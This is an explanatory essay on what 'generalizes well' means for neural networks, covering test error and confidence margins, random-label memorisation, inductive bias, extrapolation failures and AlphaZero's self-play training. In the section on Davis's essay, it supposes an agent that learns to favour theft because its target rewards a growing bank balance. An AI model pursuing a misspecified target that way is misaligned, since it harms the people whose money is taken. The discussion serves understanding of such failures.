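# What "generalizes well" means in deep learning, and what it lets us claim

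## What "generalizes well" says about a neural network

In machine learning, generalization is success on inputs that played no part in training. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and people who work in it often sum up their results by saying that deep networks "generalize well". This is usually true in some sense, but the sense depends on which new inputs the speaker has in mind and what counts as a correct answer to them.

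A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as "cat" or "truck", through layers of simple arithmetic. Even a small network has many parameters. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe one with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on only 50,000 examples from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

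Training usually begins with random parameters. A program runs a few training examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Most published classification scores are error rates, but training uses smoother losses because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged.

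The target function is the mapping from inputs to right answers that the network's makers want it to reproduce. The generating process is whatever produces the training inputs and their answers. For CIFAR-10, it is people taking photographs and people labelling them. Nobody can write down the target function for photographs. The makers have its values for 50,000 training images, and they want to know what the trained network does on all other inputs.

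A perfect score on the training examples does not show whether a network will do well on new ones. Phillip Isola illustrated this in a 2024 lecture at MIT with a "filing cabinet", a few lines of code that store every training input with its answer and return zero for any other input. The cabinet makes no training errors but is useless on new inputs. The standard remedy is to hold back some examples as a test set and score the network on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

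This method assumes that every example, in both training and test sets, is drawn independently from one probability distribution. The training set, the test set and future inputs are like handfuls from the same huge, well-shaken urn of labelled photographs. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are called out-of-distribution, including those that had no chance of appearing in training.

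### Error, test error and the gap

Write f for the trained network and (X, Y) for a random input with its right answer. The expected error of f is

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

where E stands for the average over the whole distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is simply the probability that f gets a fresh example wrong. It is the quantity one wants, and nobody can compute it without emptying the urn. What people can compute is the training error, which is the average loss on the training examples, and the test error, which is the average loss on the examples held back.

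The generalization gap is the expected error, R(f), minus the training error. Expected error therefore equals training error plus the gap, an identity that Hardt and Recht call tautological yet important. If training drives the training error to zero, the expected error equals the gap.

Their CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary case, makes no errors on its training images and misclassifies about 11% of the test images, so its gap is about 11 percentage points. A function that answers "cat" for every picture has a gap of zero, because with ten equally common classes it is wrong on 90% of both the training images and new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that a fixed classifier of this kind "generalizes perfectly" and is useless. Ranking by the gap alone would put this classifier above the CIFAR-10 network.

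So a small gap indicates good performance only when the training error is also small. Hardt and Recht note that some writers call the gap "generalization error", while Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* uses that term for the expected error itself. A reported "generalization error of 2%" could be either, and the cat function has a low generalization error in the first sense but a high one in the second.

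### What 300 errors in 10,000 establish

Suppose a network gets 300 of 10,000 fresh test items wrong. Its test error is 3%. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of bounded quantities, limits how far this can plausibly lie from the expected error:

P(|test error − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of test items and t is the distance. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which for n = 10,000 is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. With 95% confidence, R(f) lies within about 1.4 percentage points of 3%, between roughly 1.6% and 4.4%. The 95% is a probability over random draws of the test set, so at most one draw in twenty would give a test error further than t from R(f).

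None of this depends on the number of parameters, how the network works, or the size of its training set, so a test score can be trustworthy even when no theory explains it.

The margin is also conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where counts fluctuate most. Near 3%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about a third of a point. With either method, halving the margin takes four times as many test items. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that estimating the error to within one point takes about 10,000 items by the worst-case normal approximation and about 15,000 by Hoeffding. The second figure uses the one-sided inequality, which guards against a miss in only one direction; the two-sided version above needs about 18,400. By a bound that Hardt and Recht derive, a network with no mistakes on 10,000 items could still have an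 expected error of up to about 0.03%, again at 95% confidence.

All of this assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the network. If a team scores twenty networks on the same 10,000 items, any of the scores could be misleading, so the margin must widen to about 1.8 points to cover all twenty at once. If the team then uses those scores to design another network, the calculation no longer applies, because the new network depends on the test set. This has happened often with popular public test sets. Dive into Deep Learning calls it adaptive overfitting, and adds that the worst-case theory may overstate the harm it does in practice.

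The other condition is that new data must come from the same distribution as the test items. Hardt and Recht describe how, in 1693, the astronomer Edmund Halley built a life table from records of births and deaths in Breslau and saw that such a table could be used to price the annuities the English crown was then selling. More records would have given him a more exact estimate of how long people lived in Breslau, but they could not have shown whether the English died at the same ages. The 3% likewise applies only to the distribution that supplied the test items, and the margin of 1.4 points does not account for using the network on data from a different one.

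### How one phrase came to cover several claims

Machine learning took the word "generalize" from both statistics and psychology, where it has always had somewhat different meanings. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the Perceptron, a machine that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. Theorists soon proved a modest result about it: if a linear function can separate the images, the Perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes before it classifies them all correctly. After a press conference in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious. From 1964, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the mathematics of the statistical sense, a general theory of how far a function's error on a sample can differ from its error on the population.

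Psychologists used "generalization" for the way people form concepts. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of the word into a process (building a rule from examples), a product (the rule) and an operator (applying the rule to new data). The statistical sense covers only the operator, and the established theory covers it only when training and test data share a distribution. Ilievski and colleagues find that no guarantees hold in general when the distributions differ.

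Most technical writing uses "generalizes well" in the statistical sense without saying so. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, deep networks "generalize remarkably well" across computer vision, language, health records, protein folding, board games and more. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) opens with the same three words and a similar list. This is a fair summary of test errors, but a reader from outside the field could easily take it to mean that the networks cope well with unfamiliar situations.

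*Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* (Jang, 2017) distinguishes "weak" from "strong" generalization. Weak generalization is success on test data from the training distribution or a slightly disturbed version of it, since in practice there is always some disturbance, such as sensor noise or a cloudy day. Strong generalization is success on data from a very different distribution produced by the same underlying process.

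This distinction is hard to maintain for adversarial inputs, which someone has searched for because the network gets them wrong. Often they are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice. Jang counts them under weak generalization because they look like ordinary data. But a search for failures doesn't sample at random, so a low test error puts no limit on how often the search succeeds.

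Jang's favourite case of strong generalization is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely from games against itself. He describes it as outwitting human players, whose style of play was absent from its training. This is imprecise, because the matches its makers published were against earlier AlphaGo programs, which had themselves beaten human professionals. The example is also odd because Jang's own table rates strong generalization "mega-hard" for reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero. It is persuasive partly because Go has fixed rules. A new opponent, human or program, can bring unfamiliar positions, but the same rules still determine who has won.

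In the everyday sense, generalizing well means more than handling unfamiliar positions. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, count it as generalization when capabilities that arise from one task are used to solve different ones. Ilievski and colleagues stress that people can do this from a few examples, which they attribute to strong prior expectations about physics and behaviour, formed by evolution and experience. A sample from the training distribution doesn't test for this ability, however large the sample is.

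The meaning of "generalization" is still changing. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) defines generalization in language models as behaviour that stays the same when a user rewords a request. It compares eleven models' responses to original and reworded prompts and finds none that was stable throughout. Such instability matters to users, but the paper's measure of consistency compares a model's responses only with each other. A model that, like the cat function, always gave the same answer would therefore score perfectly even if that answer were wrong.

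### What fixes the right answer, and where the test takes place

Most claims that a neural network generalizes well can be classified by what determines the right answer and what the network is tested on. In Go, a program can determine the winner by applying the rules. The right label for a photograph is whatever people would say it shows, which makes it a human-judged target. Testers may try the network on inputs from the training distribution, on inputs from another distribution, or on a new task. Every combination of target and test occurs.

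| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program fixes the answer | Positions from the same kind of self-play games as the training set | Positions that arise against human opponents | A game with rules the system has never met |
| People fix the answer | Fresh photographs from the source of the training set | Hand-drawn sketches, after training on machine-made outlines | A category that someone explains with two or three pictures |

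The entry about sketches describes a real case. Isola and his collaborators trained a network to turn outlines into photographs of cats. Human drawings were expensive, so they made the outlines by running an edge detector over real photographs. The network also worked on hand-drawn sketches, which look quite different from the edge detector's output. When Isola drew a cat with three eyes, the network produced a cat with three eyes.

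That case shows why it is a mistake to contrast networks that generalize well "on generated data" with networks that generalize "like humans", as people often do. The two phrases answer different questions. "On generated data" describes where the training examples came from, and hints that a program can mark the answers. "Like humans" usually means that the test inputs are unfamiliar or the task is new, though it can also mean that people are the judges. A program generated the inputs for the cat network, but only people can judge whether a three-eyed cat is a good rendering of a three-eyed sketch. AlphaGo Zero trained only on generated games and played unfamiliar opponents. A photograph classifier with a 3% test error has a human-judged target but has been tested on nothing unfamiliar. Doing well in one cell of the table is not evidence of doing well in the neighbouring cells, and the right-hand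 column needs its own measures, such as François Chollet's, which relates the skill a learner gains on new tasks to its experience and prior knowledge.

Some targets fit neither row neatly. How a protein folds and whether a patient survives are facts of nature, but a laboratory or a hospital has to find them out. For checking, these targets are closer to the human-judged row, because nobody can get the answer on demand for whatever input they choose.

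Because of that practical difference, the first question matters even when the scores agree. A 3% test error supports the same statistical statement, with the same margin, whether the test set is photographs labelled by people or positions scored by a program. But a program that can score any legal position can score millions of strange ones, while someone has to hire the labellers again for strange photographs, and they may disagree about what the photographs show.

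## Why networks fit new examples, and what decides their answers elsewhere

A test score can show that a network does well on new examples from the training distribution, but not why. The reason isn't obvious, because a network with more parameters than training examples has room to store every answer, like Isola's filing cabinet.

### Networks can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks can memorise their training data. They gave each CIFAR-10 training photograph a label picked at random from the ten classes, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They then trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the true ones. Because the random labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could only get them right by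 memorising them.

The networks memorised them almost perfectly. These are the accuracies of three networks, in per cent, with the usual aids against overfitting switched off:

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
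| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Guessing would score 10%. Inception's generalization gap is about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones, although the network and training procedure are the same. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the scrambled share grew. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

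Only the labels changed between the two runs, so any explanation for the small gap with true labels must involve the labels. This rules out several standard explanations. Theorists in the tradition of Vapnik and Chervonenkis derive an upper limit on the gap from the capacity of the set of functions a network can compute. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best function in the set matches random labels, on average. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the resulting limit is too high to exclude anything. High capacity also requires relatively few parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any set of outputs for n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of what Inception has.

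Another standard explanation is regularization, meaning anything added to training to discourage complicated fits. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. Training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs instead raised it to 89.31%. Neither can be the main reason for Inception's accuracy, which was already above 85% without them.

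In the same table, Inception and the plain network have about the same number of parameters and both fit the true training labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies differ by 33 points. Inception applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, whereas the plain network has to learn about each position separately. So the training examples alone do not determine which function a network computes, even when it fits them all. The function also depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function that fits the examples over another.

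### Double descent and the preference for simple functions

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent. The rise happens when the model has barely enough parameters to fit every training example, and the second fall happens when it grows well past that point. Statisticians long expected only the first fall and the rise, because a model with enough freedom starts to fit chance patterns in its sample.

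A common explanation for the second fall is that when a model has barely enough parameters to fit the training points, very few functions are available that fit them all, and those may have to vary sharply between points. A much larger model can fit the same points with many different functions, some of them smooth, and training tends to find a smooth one.

A model with two parameters shows how training can have such a tendency. The model multiplies the first input number by w₁ and the second by w₂, then adds the results. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. Any pair with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 1) and (100, −98). If training starts from zero, each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both parameters by the same amount, because the two inputs are equal. Training therefore stops at (1, 1), the fitting pair with the smallest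 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). On the new input (1, 0), this pair gives 1, while (100, −98) gives 100. The starting point and the training method determine which answer the model gives, since both pairs fit the training example perfectly and have the same loss.

Zhang and colleagues proposed this as a partial parallel for deep networks, and they were right to be cautious, because a smaller norm doesn't reliably mean a better function. When they fitted a linear model of this kind to handwritten digits, preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

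A preference for gentle functions also helps only if the target is gentle. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) make this their main objection to explanations based only on the network. In photographs, brightness usually changes slowly from one pixel to the next but jumps at the edges of objects, and similar patterns recur at different scales. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks do well on images because their preferences suit this structure, and that classical theory misses this because it allows for any distribution, however hard to learn from. The random-label experiment fits their view, since the photographs kept their structure but the labels no longer followed it, and the same preferences didn't help networks predict the labels of new images.

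As of 2026, nobody has combined these partial explanations into a complete one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book-length survey of the theory, describes the field as a set of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions. A theorem about very wide networks may explain why training succeeds but not how the network learns useful features, and a bound on the test error may be valid but too loose to be useful.

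### Why universal approximation doesn't explain it

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) calls it misleading to explain the success of neural networks by the universal approximation theorems, as people often do, because histograms can also approximate any continuous function. Roughly, the theorems state that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some large enough network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. A histogram, which divides the inputs into bins and gives one answer per bin, can do the same if its bins are narrow enough.

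Histograms are impractical for classifying photographs, though. Even with only two bins per colour value, dark and bright, a CIFAR-10 image falls into one of 2³⁰⁷² bins, a number with 925 digits. The 50,000 training images would leave almost all of them empty, so a new photograph would almost certainly land in a bin with no answer. The theorem guarantees that good settings of the bins exist, but it gives no reason to expect that a training set will lead to them. The same is true of networks.

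Ebtekar and colleagues show how little we can infer from examples alone. Suppose that inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the examples are 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these examples, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0. Most people would answer 0, but the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also fits the examples, and it gives 9. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems. Averaged over all possible targets, no method beats guessing on inputs it hasn't seen. Past experience doesn't remove this limit, because guessing the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it.

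Whether f(x) = x is simpler than the odd cubic depends on the language used to describe them, since a suitable choice of notation gives the cubic the shorter formula. Ebtekar and colleagues address this by starting from Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor from the 1960s that averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They let the programs consult everything the predictor already has access to, so a program's length is measured relative to that information. They then prove that another method can do substantially better than this predictor only if its code already contains extra information about the data.

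No computer can carry out this procedure, so its relevance to real networks depends on whether training does something similar. Some evidence suggests that it does. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Picking settings at random until the network fits the training data would therefore probably produce one of these simpler functions. But gradient descent doesn't pick settings at random, and a narrow network isn't the same thing as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general. Even if it does, the theory couldn't be used to predict how a particular network will respond to a particular strange input.

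### A curve that is accurate inside its range and wrong outside

How data and bias each shape a network's answers is easiest to see with a single input number. Suppose the target is y = x², the training data give its exact value at every tenth from −1 to 1, and we join neighbouring points with straight lines. A small network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, can compute the resulting function exactly, because such networks always compute functions made of straight pieces.

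Between neighbouring points a and b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest halfway between them, where it is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. So the fit is off by at most 0.0025 between −1 and 1, and no test set drawn from that range will show a larger error.

The last piece rises from 0.81 at x = 0.9 to 1 at x = 1, a slope of 1.9. If it continues in a straight line, it gives 1 + 2 × 1.9 = 4.8 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. The error of 4.2 is 1,680 times the largest error inside the range.

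More data from the same range would hardly improve the answer at x = 3. Placing points every 0.05 cuts the largest error inside the range to a quarter, but only moves the answer at x = 3 from 4.8 to 4.9. As the points get closer together, that answer approaches 5 but never exceeds it. Fitting a parabola to any three of the points would give 9, but only because the method assumes a parabola.

The parabola would be wrong for a different target, one equal to x² between −1 and 1 and to 2|x| − 1 everywhere else. Apart from a factor of two, this is the Huber loss, which statisticians use to keep extreme values from dominating a fit. Its value at 3 is 5, so the straight-line answer of 4.8 is nearly right and the parabola is off by 4. Both targets give the same training data, which determine the answers, to within a small error, where there are data. Inductive bias determines them everywhere else.

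Trained networks behave in much the same way. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on x² between −3 and 3, changing only the function that each unit applies to its input. All three fitted almost exactly inside the range. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in a nearly straight line, giving about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, followed the curve best for some distance. But in a separate run, a GELU network gave about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

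These differences couldn't have been predicted from test error, because it doesn't depend on a network's answers to inputs that the test distribution never produces. In 2024, Patrik Reizinger and colleagues similarly argued that language models with equal test loss can differ in important ways out of distribution, so test loss can't be used to predict those differences.

It is also unsafe to train several networks and trust them where they agree. Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on sin(x² + y²), a function that ripples outwards from the origin. At distances beyond the training data, the networks disagreed with one another by only about a quarter of their actual error. They had similar inductive biases and made similar errors.

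### Is deep learning just function approximation?

Zack M. Davis (2024), in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, argues that people should describe neural networks as fitted curves. The long phrase at the end of the title is his substitute for "deep neural networks", and the essay replaces most of the field's vocabulary in the same mocking way. He is criticizing a picture that he thinks many readers of AI-safety forums have absorbed, in which training a network is like breeding an animal that may turn on its owner. He found nothing like it in the standard textbooks, which treat the subject as computational statistics.

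His best example is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. It used Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. In Pong, a situation might be six continuously varying numbers for the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The exact combination almost never recurs, so the table would nearly always lack an entry for the current situation. The researchers replaced the table with a network, which gives similar values to similar situations. Davis finds this much less mysterious than the news that a digital brain had taught itself to play, and he seems right.

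Davis applies the same reasoning to worries about what networks "want". A line fitted to points by minimising squared error contains no representation of squared error and no wish to reduce it. He allows that a function approximator could turn out to implement an agent, but thinks it more likely that people will build agents on purpose, with networks as components. He expects some of these agents to do harm because their makers chose the wrong function to approximate. For example, if a system learns which actions increase the money in a bank account, and theft increases it, the system will favour theft because it has generalized well from a badly chosen target.

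Some replies to the post accepted the description but denied that it settles much. One commenter pointed out that the description predicts a network's behaviour on new inputs only if we can say which function, among those that fit the training data, the network will learn. The usual answer is "the simplest", but the commenter gave two problems on which the ordinary measures of simplicity seem to fail.

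In sparse parity with noise, the input is a string of bits, say 100 of them, and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of 1s appears among, say, 20 particular bits. The learner doesn't know which 20, and some of the answers in the data are wrong. A tiny circuit can compute the function, but it is very hard for networks to learn from random examples. Protein folding seems extremely complicated, yet networks predict it well. If we explain these results by saying that networks favor simple functions, we need a measure of simplicity that ranks folding as simpler than parity.

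Davis suggested that parity is harder than it sounds, because every error flips the answer, and that protein folding must be easier than it sounds, or evolution could not have used it. He also conceded that a small circuit can be hard to find among all those that might have produced the same data. There are about 536 quintillion ways to choose 20 bits from 100, and a guess with 19 of them right does no better than chance. Another commenter noted that the difficulty depends on how the examples are obtained. Someone who could choose the inputs could find the relevant bits by flipping one at a time and checking whether the answer changed, but a network trained on a fixed random sample can't do that.

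The commenter is right that there is no agreed measure of simplicity that predicts what networks learn, but wrong that every published limit on test error is vacuous in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues cite several that aren't, including one from 2017 for networks with many more parameters than examples and one from 2024 for large language models. These limits concern the average error on the training distribution, so they don't help predict what a network will do in a situation unlike its training, which is what the commenter cared about.

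Other commenters objected that the description omits how the network computes its function. Two networks may agree on every position in a chess database even though one has stored patterns and the other looks a few moves ahead. They may still differ on a position unlike any in the database, which is one reason to test chess transformers on unseen kinds of board. One commenter added the correction that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not piecewise linear, because the way they combine parts of the input depends on the input itself.

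These objections show that "function approximation" is a true but incomplete description. It corrects the idea that training puts a goal into a network by some obscure process, and it directs attention to the training data, which usually explains an odd answer. But it applies equally to a histogram, to Inception trained on true labels, and to Inception trained on random ones. To know whether a network will work somewhere new, a reader also needs to know which function it approximates and how.

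### A network's bias and a person's beliefs

People also go beyond their data when they extend what they know to a new case, but they can usually give reasons, and they draw on a lifetime of examples from outside the problem. That holds even if brains also learn by dense sampling, as some people argue. Suppose a planner has several years of forecasting questions with their outcomes and wants answers to questions about the next few years. A network trained on the old questions will extend its fit to the new ones in whatever way has the smallest norm, or is easiest for gradient descent to reach. There is no reason for its answers to resemble what a well-informed person would believe after studying the same record.

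One proposed remedy is to train the network on human forecasts instead of the old record. People study the record and then forecast the answers to a random sample of the new questions. The network trains on those forecasts and answers the remaining new questions, which come from the same distribution as the sample. People use their judgement to apply the past to the new questions, so the network only has to generalize in-distribution, which we can check with a test set.

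This doesn't remove the network's own bias, since two architectures trained on the same forecasts would still answer some questions differently. It also protects only average performance. A network that gives a disastrous answer once in a million questions will probably pass any test of ordinary size. The quality of the forecasts is also limited by the skill of the people who make them.

### Does only exact computation carry over?

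Rocha and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from examples like x². They claim that a model generalizes out of distribution only when what it computes is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. A formula for x² meets this condition, but a chain of straight lines does not, however short the lines are.

Their best evidence is the function |x|, which consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes zero can recover this function, and then gives almost exactly the right answer at any distance. If networks extrapolated badly because they were too small or had too little data, they should do badly here as well. Success depends on whether the target is of a kind that the network can compute exactly, and whether the data show enough of it. For example, a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will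 not produce the other forty-seven, even though the sawtooth is also made of straight pieces.

As a general claim about generalization, this is either too strong or close to a definition. In the x² example, the straight-line fit gives 1.095 at x = 1.05, just outside the data, where the answer is 1.1025. That error of 0.0075 is three times the largest error inside the range, but still negligible for most purposes. Rocha and colleagues accept that a model can be accurate on shifted data without being exact, and don't count this against their claim. They say that to refute it, a continuous system would have to match the target exactly, with no decline, on a shift chosen by an adversary. But a network that managed this would look very much like the |x| network, which they count as exact. Its success would be taken as further evidence for the claim unless someone could show independently that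 its computation was not equivalent to the target.

Kang and colleagues found that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards one constant answer as the inputs become less like the training data. That answer is roughly the best single answer for the training data. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about runaway errors to networks that output unbounded numbers and do not rescale their internal values. They add that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than an extreme number, because people are less likely to suspect it.

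Exact methods depend on inductive bias too. Rocha and colleagues also ran a formula-searching program on the rippling target, and it recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points. When they removed sine from the permitted operations, the program returned a wrong formula without warning, although a much larger error on the training points could have revealed the mistake. The program could find the exact formula because a person had included sine. For targets that people judge, there may be no such operation to include. Nobody has an exact rule for what makes a picture a good rendering of a sketched cat, yet Isola's network, trained on machine-made outlines, also worked on hand-drawn ones.

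The claim is most useful when a system feeds its own outputs back in as inputs over many steps. Suppose each step doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001. After twenty steps, the total error is about 105. If each step instead passed on the error unchanged and added 0.0001, the total would be 0.002. A step that computes its rule exactly adds no error, however many times it runs. Whether errors grow or merely add up depends on the task, and testing single steps on the training distribution can't distinguish the two cases.

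## Checking the fit when a program supplies the right answers

If a program supplies the right answers, anyone can choose new inputs and compare the network's answers with the program's. The conclusions we can draw from the comparison depend on what the program computes. In chess and Go, the program may apply an exact rule, estimate an answer that nobody can compute exactly, or produce a target from the learning system's own play.

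### Rules, estimates and self-play targets

A short program can decide whether a chess move is legal or whether a position is checkmate, and its answer is correct by definition. The rules also fix, in principle, who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly. Write V(s) for the value of position s to the player about to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is over at s, the rules give V(s) directly. Otherwise

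V(s) = the largest value of −V(next position) over all legal moves

because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. This defines the value of every position, but computing it means following every line of play to its end. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so six turns can unfold in about 30⁶, or 729 million, ways. Programmers have worked out exact values for chess endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. For almost everything else, and for nearly all of Go, one can know the rules perfectly without knowing who is winning.

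An oracle is a program that can supply an answer for any input one chooses. The move checker is an exact oracle. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is an approximate one. It looks ahead along many lines of play, evaluates the positions it reaches, and reports the advantage in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. Its evaluations are usually excellent but can be badly wrong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Stockfish's opponent was losing but built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and put its own advantage at seven pawns. For over 100 moves it reported an advantage of more than three pawns, which the paper equates with a better than 99% chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw. A network that copied Stockfish perfectly would have made the same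 mistake, and anyone using Stockfish as the answer key would have marked the correct evaluation wrong.

In self-play, the targets come from games that a system plays against itself. DeepMind (2017) described its program AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher". The program's targets were the moves its search favoured and the results of its games, so they changed as it improved.

### AlphaZero's training loop

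AlphaZero applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, with a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns.

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each legal move. The value, v, estimates the result of the game on the same scale from −1 to 1.

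Before each move in training, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At each step it favours moves with a high policy probability, good average results so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the value to the averages for the moves that led there. If the line reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the value instead. The shares of simulations that began with each available move form a new set of probabilities, p_search. The program picks its actual move at random using these probabilities. It also adds some noise to the policy so the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise neglect.

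When the game ends, the rules give its result, z. Each position then becomes a training example with z and p_search as its targets, and gradient descent lowers the loss

(z − v)² − p_search · log p

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The dot means multiplying the two lists move by move and adding up the products. The updated network then plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the old one, but AlphaZero dropped this test and always uses the latest parameters.

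Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search runs 200, 560 and 40 of its 800 simulations on them, so p_search is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If v was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term of the loss is 0.9² = 0.81 and the second is 1.10. Training will raise the probability of the second move, so the next search from a similar position will explore that move more from the start. The network learns to produce immediately what previously took 800 simulations, and a search that starts from the improved network can do better than the last one.

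The loss is a poor guide to how well the system plays. Even if the policy matched p_search exactly, the second term would be 0.75, because the search divided its simulations among several moves. The first term can also have a minimum above zero. If the player to move wins 60% of the self-play games from some position and loses the other 40%, the best possible v is 0.2, and the average squared error is still 0.96. The same position might be a certain win with perfect play. A network can also have a low loss because it matches the results of a bad search.

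The targets also shift during training, so losses from different stages are hard to compare. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that early in training the network's values depended mainly on material (which pieces each side has left). King safety and piece mobility became important only relatively late.

Silver and colleagues therefore measured AlphaZero's strength by playing matches. With a minute per move for each side, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish that had won a computer championship. The rules of chess determined these results, even though AlphaZero had learned from targets that changed during training. The match is good evidence that AlphaZero was stronger than that opponent under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the value AlphaZero assigned to any particular position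 was correct.

### Unlimited labels and limited coverage

AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself over nine hours. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes self-play as a theoretically unlimited source of data if a computer can simulate the game perfectly and there is a clear way to win. Similar conditions hold when developers train language models on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check.

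With more data from the same distribution, a network is less able to do well in training by memorising. But even when a program can label any position, some positions may be missing from the training data. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes how each AlphaZero game starts from the initial position and follows moves chosen by the system's own search. A position reached only through moves the search would almost never choose may not appear in 44 million games. The exploration noise helps, but the positions it produces are still close to the system's usual play.

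Common positions also dominate the training data. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) tracked the error of AlphaZero's value output on Connect Four and found that training reduced it first on the most frequent positions. Suppose, for example, that a game has a million positions and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The thousand most common positions would make up about 52% of the data, while the rarest would appear about once in every 14 million examples. A network could be wrong about most of the million positions and still have a low average error.

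The same paper found that in Checkers and Oware, a traditional African board game, making the network larger eventually made the system worse. It links this to how these games converge on a small set of endings, which makes some late positions unusually frequent.

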